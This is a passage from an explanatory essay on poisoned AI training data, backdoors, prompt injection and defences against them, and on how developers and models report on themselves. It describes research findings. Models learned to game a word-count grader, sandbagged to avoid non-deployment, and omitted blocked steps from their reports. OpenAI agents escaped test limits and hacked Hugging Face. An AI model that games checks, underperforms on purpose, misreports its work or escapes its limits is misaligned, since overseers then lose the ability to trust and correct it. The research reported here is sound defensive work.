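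Small amounts of ordinary misinformation can also make a model's answers more harmful without any trigger. Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

Text on the web does not automatically end up in a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They inserted their text into copies of the pages, so they posted nothing online. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, the software that extracts plain text kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and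 5.5% of those then passed the usual filters for language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The result, 0.13% of all pages, is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large training collection, but it assumes that somebody comments on every page that allows it. The researchers estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the collection. Text in automated advertisements would not get in, because text extraction leaves it out.

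### Whether later training removes the poison

After this first stage, developers train the model further on more carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. One might hope this clean training would also remove anything strangers had planted.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a backdoor planted in a model's initial training text can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial text, then put the models through three stages of clean training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. They tried each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued a harmful command at least once.

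| Parameters | Success when the trigger was an ordinary expression | Success when the trigger was a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count an attack as successful if any of 32 tries produced the command, so they overstate how often a single request would produce it. Without the trigger, the command appeared in no more than 0.06% of answers. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

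The number of poisoned documents was also large, about 500,000. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model still issued the command for 1.4% of prompts that contained the rare string, though this figure comes from a single training run.

Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, then on clean data. Larger models lost more of the slant. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, while those with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. The two teams used different models and kinds of text, so their results don't settle how size affects the survival of poison. Another possible reason for the difference is that clean training data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to correct the behaviour, but may gradually weaken a general preference. However, Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly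 weakened a backdoor.

### Manipulated ratings

Some developers ask users to approve or reject a model's answers, then train the model on these ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who exploits this by choosing his questions and approving false answers, though he can't write the answers himself.

Manipulating 200 of 2,000 ratings raised the rate at which a model with 7 billion parameters chose a false statement about something imaginary from 5% to 65% of multiple-choice tests. With false financial news, 100 manipulated ratings among 10,000 honest ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. Success again depended mainly on the number of manipulated ratings, not their share.

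Multiple-choice tests probably overstate the danger in normal use. When the researchers asked open questions about imaginary things or the news, the model went back to its original answers at most of the doses tested. In a preliminary test with half of 10,000 ratings manipulated, 16% of answers contained false content. The researchers call the effect of a second training method comparable, but their figures for it are much lower, at 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open answers.

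Computer code was an exception. After 200 manipulated ratings, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open answers. It could probably already produce the insecure code, so the ratings only had to make it do so more often. An accusation against an obscure person is more like an invented fact, so ratings seem an inefficient way to plant one. They might work better if a model already tends to describe the person's clan or religion as dangerous.

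### Altered public datasets

AI agents that do research often search for datasets themselves. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, altered real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination, police traffic stops and the safety of self-driving cars. They stored the altered datasets on four data-sharing sites, where only the agents in the experiment could find them. Then they gave three agents research questions that did not mention the datasets.

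The agents downloaded the altered data in 84.2% of 450 runs. They accepted it without any caveat in 49.6% of runs and flagged a problem in only 6%. When they flagged a problem, they usually attributed it to an honest mistake. Codex accepted the data without caveat in 31.3% of its runs, Claude Code in 55.3% and Gemini CLI in 62.0%. Data altered to reverse the original finding worked about as well as data altered to exaggerate it.

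Genuine data did not always help. Some altered datasets had descriptions that criticised the originals, and agents sometimes repeated the criticism. One agent wrote that an altered dataset came from a pre-registered study, which nobody had claimed. Asking for a more critical analysis reduced false conclusions, but largely because the agents downloaded the altered data less often. It did not make them reliably better at noticing the manipulation.

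If agents at two intelligence services found the same altered database, their reports would seem to confirm each other even though both relied on that database.

### Instructions hidden in a report

A report can also contain instructions for the model, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is supposed to process as text, and it may fail to tell them apart.

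Suppose a tip about a visa violation includes a sentence telling the model to choose the most urgent category and leave out any mention of a debt. An analyst who reads the whole tip will probably notice the sentence, unless it is somewhere people seldom look, but one who starts with the model's summary may miss it. Grading the tip's credibility offers little protection, because the accusation may be true and other evidence can't confirm or contradict an instruction.

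Software that looks for hidden instructions would not detect altered data. The datasets used by Gyevnár and colleagues contained false numbers and misleading descriptions but no commands to the agents. Conversely, checking the facts in a tip could miss a hidden instruction.

Limiting what the model can do is more dependable than relying on it to detect every malicious sentence. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents few permissions and checking risky commands before they run. An agency that receives tips could also have people read a random sample in full, including tips the model rated unimportant. A hidden instruction is strong evidence of manipulation, because an honest informant has almost no reason to write one. The agency would still need to find out who wrote it, since the informant may have forwarded someone else's document.

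### Checking where data comes from

Developers can filter training data by its provenance, the record of who first wrote it and how it reached them, for example by preferring established publishers to anonymous comments. But a filter has to be almost perfect if a few hundred documents are enough to do harm. If an attacker gets 5,000 documents into a collection, a filter that removes 95% of them leaves 250. Having experts read everything instead would be impractical and far too expensive, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of AI in health systems.

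Reputation is an imperfect substitute. Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018), in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*, built software to judge the credibility of Reddit posts about computer security. The software agreed with human judges 71.5% of the time and let through 26% of the posts they considered not credible. The post's age and the author's standing on the site were among the strong signs of credibility. An attacker could acquire both by posting accurate information for a year, much as the militia built its record on roads.

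Provenance checks worked much better for altered datasets. Gyevnár and colleagues told the agents to look for papers that had used a dataset, check its popularity, test its numbers for anomalies, compare it with related data and consider whether somebody had manipulated it. With this audit, the agents never accepted altered data without a caveat, and they flagged it in 77% of runs. They wrongly advised against a genuine dataset in three cases, which the researchers report as 2%. When told only to be honest, rigorous and critical, the agents still accepted altered data without a caveat 16.7% of the time.

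Disagreement with other datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating in the audit, followed by statistical anomalies. Several organisations may publish figures on traffic stops or births, but an army may have no other data on who uses a disused mill. Even with the audit, agents analysed altered data in 40% of runs, and in 8.7% some of the false results reached the final report with a caveat or partial warning.

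### Removing unusual entries

Another approach is to remove outliers, entries that look unlike the rest, which can work well against crude poisoning. Draganov and colleagues tried two filters on a known attack that inserted an odd word into training examples, and both caught every poisoned example.

The same filters failed against the hidden preferences in *Phantom Transfer*, where the poisoned examples contained no obvious reference to the favoured subject. Neither filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the AI model doing the filtering exactly how the attack worked. The filters flagged a similar share of clean examples, so they did little better than chance. Four statistical methods that look for unusual groups of examples also left the preferences largely in place. Having another model reword every example usually weakened the preferences but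 did not reliably remove them.

These results count less against outlier removal than they seem to, because every training example in the main tests was poisoned. Outlier removal looks for a suspicious minority, so it can't work without an honest majority for comparison. The researchers also tested a backdoor version in which half of the examples were clean, and both the attack-aware filter and the rewording still failed. They did not show how well outlier removal would work against their method when only one example in a thousand is poisoned.

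In the study by Graf and colleagues, rewording also removed crude poison from the planted web text, but about two-thirds of the slanted claims survived. A claim that one company's cars are less reliable keeps its meaning when reworded, and so does an accusation.

### Medians and trimmed means

For numbers, an analyst can limit the effect of false entries without identifying them. Suppose nine honest informants estimate how many fighters are in a village:

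18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 22, 23, 24

Suppose the honest reports average 21. If two liars each report 200, the average rises to about 54, but the median, the middle value, is 22. A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed number of reports at each end and averages the rest, is 21.7 when the two highest and two lowest values are dropped.

| Liars who report 200 | Average | Median | Mean after removing two at each end |
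|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0 | 21 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 53.5 | 22 | 21.7 |
| 3 | 65.8 | 22 | 44.0 |
| 8 | 105.2 | 24 | 104.0 |
| 10 | 115.2 | 200 | 116.8 |

The trimmed mean fails when a third liar joins, because the analyst removes only two reports from each end. The median stays within the range of the honest answers as long as liars are a minority, then jumps to 200 when ten liars outnumber the nine honest informants. Liars who report a believable 24 can't move the median as far, but they are harder to detect.

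Both methods assume that most informants have roughly accurate information. If 200 fighters arrived last night and only two informants saw them, the median discards those two accurate reports just as it would discard false ones. The methods also need several estimates of the same quantity, so they don't help with a single accusation.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

An army that buys a model usually can't inspect its training data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models to test whether such a buyer could find a hidden trigger. The inspector has full access to the model and knows what behaviour to look for, but has no clean copy to compare it with.

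In the most effective search, the researchers added each of about 24,000 words and word fragments to about 150 test prompts, then ranked the additions by how often they set off the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. None of the three more sophisticated search methods ever found it.

The researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates, though. A real inspector's list might not include it, and is much less likely to if the trigger is a phrase or a style of writing. A high rank can also be meaningless. In one model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates set off the same behaviour. The researchers could separate many triggers from false leads by measuring how each candidate affected the model internally, but no method found every backdoor.

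They also suggest watching for changes in scores on a truthfulness test, where some poisoned models' scores differed from clean models' by up to 10%. An inspector without a clean copy of the model would struggle to measure such a change.

Asking a model about its preferences can reveal poisoning that has no trigger. Draganov and colleagues used another model to judge the answers, and it flagged a problem in every test of a model with a simple hidden preference. It also flagged a problem in 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning was much less effective against backdoors.

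### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The method divides the training records into separate parts, using a fixed rule based only on each record's content, and trains one model on each part. The models then vote on every answer. Adding or removing one record changes only one part, so it can change only one vote.

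The number of added or removed records that cannot change the result is at least

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − 1) ÷ 2, rounded down

If 50 models split their votes 33 to 17, the formula gives (33 − 17 − 1) ÷ 2 = 7.5, so seven false records cannot change the result. Even if each one moved a vote from the winner to the runner-up, the winner would still lead 26 to 24, though an eighth could produce a tie.

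| Vote among 50 models | Added or removed records that can't change the result |
|---|---|
| 26 to 24 | 0 |
| 33 to 17 | 7 |
| 40 to 10 | 14 |
| 50 to 0 | 24 |

Rewriting an existing record can do more damage, because the change may move it to a different part. One model then loses the original and another gains the false version, so a single rewritten record can change two votes. With a vote of 33 to 17, the guarantee would cover only three such records, but it covers seven if the altered records stay in the same parts. For attacks that change only a record's label, such as labeling a picture of a dog "cat", Levine and Feizi keep each record in the same part by ignoring labels when they assign records to parts.

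When the method was tested on recognising handwritten digits, the answer for at least half of the test images was safe against more than 500 added or removed training images. The figure was 20 for traffic signs and nine for small photographs of animals and vehicles. In harder tasks the models make more mistakes and disagree more, especially because each one learns from only a small part of the data.

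*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on any defence: if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, a collection of *N* examples can withstand at most a number of false ones roughly proportional to *N* ÷ *n*. If the conjecture is right, voting among models comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided that those models learn as efficiently as possible. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee from voting also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

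This guarantee would be hard to extend to the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. At least 501 models would all have to agree, and each would be much weaker because it would be trained on only about 1/501 of the available text. Splitting the data into fewer parts might still help in practice, though without a guarantee. If the 250 documents fell evenly into 50 parts, each model would be trained on about five of them, and even 100 were not enough in those experiments. This is a reason to test the method on language models.

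### A lie about one person

A few poisoned entries in a dataset can matter a great deal, as can a few false reports from informants, and a large collection does not by itself protect against either. Curveball's reports, for example, strongly influenced the Iraq estimate. An agency that collects ten times as many reports may still base a particular decision on the same false one.

But in most of these experiments, teaching a model a new behaviour took hundreds of documents or more, all promoting the same thing. A defender can at least look for that pattern. The militia needs only one tip about the mill. If the tip gives a real place, a plausible date and an ordinary kind of weapon, it need not look statistically unusual.

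Poisoned entries aimed at one person are hard to find even when there are hundreds of them. In some *ToxScreen* models, the poison had no trigger word and produced negative answers whenever one famous person came up. In the most successful version for each of six base models, 55% to 100% of the answers about that person were negative. Hughes and colleagues point out that searching for trigger words can't reveal this kind of poison, and that an inspector would have to suspect who the target was. An inspector could test a list of famous people, but a list of everyone an army might detain would be far longer.

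Voting would stop the militia's tip from changing the answer, but a true tip would have almost no influence either. If only one record in the army's archive mentions rockets at the mill, only one of the 50 models was trained on it, and the other 49 have no information about the rockets. In general, a guarantee that seven false records can't change a result also applies to seven true ones. This is sensible for recognising traffic signs, where thousands of examples show the same thing, but not for warnings that only one witness can give.

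Checking a model's answers against established facts has a similar limit. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues compared answers with a database of known medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This method suits facts that hold for every patient, such as what a drug treats, but no reference work lists which villagers belong to a militia.

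All these statistical defences also depend on most of the relevant data being true. Voting guarantees only that a few changes won't alter the answer the models would otherwise have given. If most of the original records were false, it protects a false answer. Suppose a Colombian unit that staged combat deaths filed ten reports, eight of which described murdered civilians as guerrillas. A model trained on those reports would learn that such victims were usually fighters, and an outlier filter might discard the two true reports.

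## When the AI model or its maker is the one reporting

The Colombian unit in that example wrote most of the records about its own conduct. People who oversee AI also often rely on records written by those they oversee, even when they suspect nobody of a crime. A model may take thousands of steps to complete a task while its user reads only the model's summary. Developers run most of the tests on their unreleased models and write the safety reports themselves. When outsiders hear of misconduct at a developer, they often hear it from an employee or a competitor.

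Self-interest has its ordinary meaning for a company, but for a model it means here only that training pushed the model towards certain reports. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. If graders prefer "all tests passed" to "I could not find the file", the model will tend to write the first, whether or not it has anything like a person's wish for approval. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint research with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training continued.

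### Confessions

One remedy is to score a model's report about its work separately from the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model. After answering a question, the model receives a request for a "confession". In it, the model lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate model grades the confession for honesty, and that grade never affects the reward for the answer.

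Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and still keep what it gained from cheating. They argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn this second reward. Suppose a real solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. A false denial in the confession might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the grader then has only one specific claim to check. If an honest admission convinces the grader more than half the time, it earns more on average than the denial.

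OpenAI tested this argument with a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and it learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. It fooled the grader more often as training continued. The same weak grader scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, not of the violations. The share of violations the model failed to confess would be about 9% if it broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

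OpenAI attributes almost all the misses to confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. These resemble an informant's honest errors. The model's confessions were closer to a selective truth in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance. The test included a warning that developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. After confession training, the model did worse on this test, although it improved on most others. Barak and colleagues found that it usually admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. They considered most of these cases borderline. But an overseer needs to know the reason, because wrong answers alone suggest only that the model lacks ability.

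The argument for honesty also depends on how easily the grader can detect a false denial. Checking the claim "I followed every instruction" takes as much work as checking the whole answer. If false denials passed 80% of the time and honest admissions only 70%, the same training would reward false denials more often. A more capable model might get better at writing denials that pass, or at admitting a trivial fault while omitting a serious one.

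Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly when asked about a problem but not volunteer one. Reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can reveal such problems. In many of their comparisons, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions helped. The comparison was imperfect because several tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, and a model that follows a hint has not necessarily done anything wrong.

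*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 launch announcement, reported that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user may then rely on an analysis without knowing that half the data never loaded. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Ordinary software could also catch an unreported missing file, because a log would show the failed attempt to open it. The result is easier to believe than praise would be, because OpenAI had little to gain from publishing unflattering findings about a product it was launching.

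### A speed-up of 1.97

Readers of a developer's safety report know who wrote it and what the company stands to gain, but they can rarely check the claims. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

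The public statement was correct on that figure, but a reader could easily have imagined a number well below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also found that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

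METR could make this comparison because Anthropic had given it the private report and other internal data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and explained that the company can't publish everything, because some information could help malicious actors or competitors. OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with staff from four organisations. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms at OpenAI for two of its evaluators, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research lab Transluce.

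| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
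| First subjects | How far AI speeds up research, and Anthropic's claims about it | Whether models work against their developers' control | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Company's power over publication | Can require redactions but not veto a report | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions, and bars results about internal-only models |
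| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and missing confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) covers the equipment and redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of that pilot. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

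### Who chooses the questions

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

OpenAI also has more control over what each team examines. It decides whether Transluce gets access beyond the agreed list, and it approves the Transluce staff who take part. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but its first assessment covers a single reinforcement learning run, the company's largest so far. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work.

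A report with a narrow scope can be correct and still miss the main problem. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. An evaluator therefore needs to see training and internal use, where the company decides how much outsiders can see. METR has more freedom at Anthropic because its access is broad, although one of its first two reports there reviewed claims that Anthropic had chosen to make.

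Employees can tell an evaluator where to look. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that staff "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx noted that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

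Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from rumors and OpenAI from an engineer's careless remark. But it can let OpenAI decide whether an accusation against it counts as confirmed. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so they would at least know that evidence was missing.

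### What a redaction tells the reader

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Under METR's older terms, Anthropic had more power over what the reviewers published but used it less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. However, they had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the later team saw far more confidential material. An evaluator with better access can reach better conclusions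 and still publish a smaller share of the evidence for them.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who can withhold facts but can't lie about them. If buyers assume the worst about anything missing, sellers do better to disclose everything. This reasoning fails when a company has a legitimate reason for secrecy. Suppose 30% of the evidence about a developer is unfavourable. If the developer redacts half of the favourable evidence and half of the unfavourable evidence for commercial reasons, readers can't infer anything from a redaction about whether the hidden evidence is unfavourable. If it redacts half of the favourable evidence and 90% of the unfavourable evidence, about 44% of what it redacts is unfavourable. Readers can't tell which policy a company follows, but an evaluator who has seen the originals can.

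Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic in November for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing the information's commercial sensitivity, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's argument against publication is weaker against this request, because a committee that kept the report secret would not speed up any competitor. The company would still have to trust the committee not to leak it.

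White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, including the estimate that its models are improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It is hard to say whether this estimate serves Anthropic's interests, since faster progress may impress investors but may also lead to stricter regulation. Either way, Anthropic's agreement adds little independent confirmation, because METR relied heavily on the company's data. METR's contribution was to check the company's interpretation against the underlying records.

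METR has interests of its own. It says on its website that it is funded by donations, that AI companies have given it free access and computing credits, and that it discloses conflicts of interest it can't remove. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it too hopes for broader access in 2027. Under Transluce's agreement, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, so at least one group besides the company's managers will see them.

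### What the law requires developers to report

These programmes are voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee (2026), asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

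California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, sets binding rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

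The Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Whether the Hugging Face attack met this definition would depend partly on how much risk it revealed, which OpenAI would be the first to judge. DHS had similar discretion when it classed its own tip tool as "not high-impact".

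The Office of Emergency Services also accepts reports from the public and can compare them with what a developer sends it, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It would be difficult to decide whether that exception covers a claim such as "not yet by a factor of 2". Developers may redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

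The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more direct ways to check. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint independent experts and test a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers. These powers come closest to the random audits that would make false reports unprofitable. But the Commission must first know which documents or behaviour to ask about, and developers know much more about both.

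### The distillation accusations

Competitors have the expertise to notice misconduct that a regulator would miss, but they also have a reason to exaggerate it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models. The technique is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

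In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

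The accusers stand to gain, because customers may avoid a cheaper Chinese model if they think its developer stole it. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and US officials have an interest in explaining why Chinese models have caught up despite those restrictions. The accusations may still be true, but only the companies that run the American models have complete records of who used them.

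Support from three agencies is independent confirmation only if the agencies had their own evidence. If they relied on the American companies' logs, their support adds little new evidence, because the accusations all come from the same source. Intercepted messages or a witness inside a Chinese laboratory would be much stronger evidence.

Some details in the logs are also stronger evidence than others. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so an ordinary programmer there would need a disguised account as much as someone copying the model would. The disguise is therefore weak evidence of copying, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Thousands of accounts sending nearly identical requests for step-by-step reasoning are better evidence, since few ordinary customers behave that way. Anthropic cited such patterns, along with internet addresses and information from other companies, but outsiders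 can't examine the accounts.

They could examine the models, because many Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. An American company could give suspicious accounts a few harmless but very unusual errors, then look for them in a competitor's next model. Shared mistakes are good evidence that one model copied another, just as they are with witnesses. The company would have to deposit the list of errors with a neutral party beforehand. Otherwise, it could search for coincidences afterwards and present them as proof. Even then, a model might have picked up the errors from web pages where users had posted Claude's answers.

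Proof of copying would not show how much it helped. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. At 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each, that would be 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the 15.5 trillion used in the initial training of Moonshot's Kimi K2. That share understates the exchanges' possible value, because developers can use a small amount of excellent material later in training, where it has more influence. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. All three may have had a stake in the answer, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question.

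Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique, which leaves open whether the companies broke the terms of service or used false accounts. The American developers' own data sources are also hard to check. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' openness, gave OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired training data for its o3 and o4-mini models.

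### Employees who speak out

An employee may know about a skipped test or a suppressed warning that no evaluator thought to ask about. The employee may also be angry about a lost promotion, hold shares in the company, plan to join a competitor or want stricter regulation. As with other informants, these motives do not by themselves make a report less credible.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and called this a "breach of trust". The three disputed its account and accused it of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was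 part of the job. OpenAI denied that it had fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

Both sides have reputations to protect, and METR is not a neutral witness, because it received the communications and also works with OpenAI. The messages could show what the researchers disclosed, but not whether OpenAI gave its real reason. To judge that, an investigator would need to know how the company had treated other employees who broke the same policies. If it had merely warned people who leaked product plans, for example, the researchers' account would be more likely.

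Some informants lose by speaking, which is evidence that they believe what they report. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. His willingness to give up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that his fears about AI were correct, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

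The law can protect an accurate report whatever the motive behind it. The EU's whistleblower directive requires that the person had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, and under its preamble the person's motives are irrelevant. The directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Britain dropped its good-faith requirement in 2013, but a tribunal can still cut compensation by up to 25% if an employee acted in bad faith. An engineer who reports a real breach to get back at a manager would therefore be fully protected under the EU directive but might receive less compensation in Britain.

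Protection under California's SB 53 also depends on reasonable belief, not motive. The Act covers staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors or most other employees. Large developers must give covered staff an anonymous way to report inside the company. The Act protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. A safety researcher who takes a concern to an outside evaluator would have to look for protection in other laws or in the evaluator's agreement.

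Whistleblower awards like the SEC's do little to encourage this kind of report, because they are paid only if there is a penalty, and a warning about a danger that has not yet caused harm may never lead to one. Fear of losing a job or shares can also discourage people who are right but unsure. An employee who thinks there is a 60% chance that a safety test was faked has useful information, but may wait for proof that only the company holds. A confidential channel to a regulator with the power to inspect would let the employee report the suspicion, and an inspector could then compare the test's logs with the published result.
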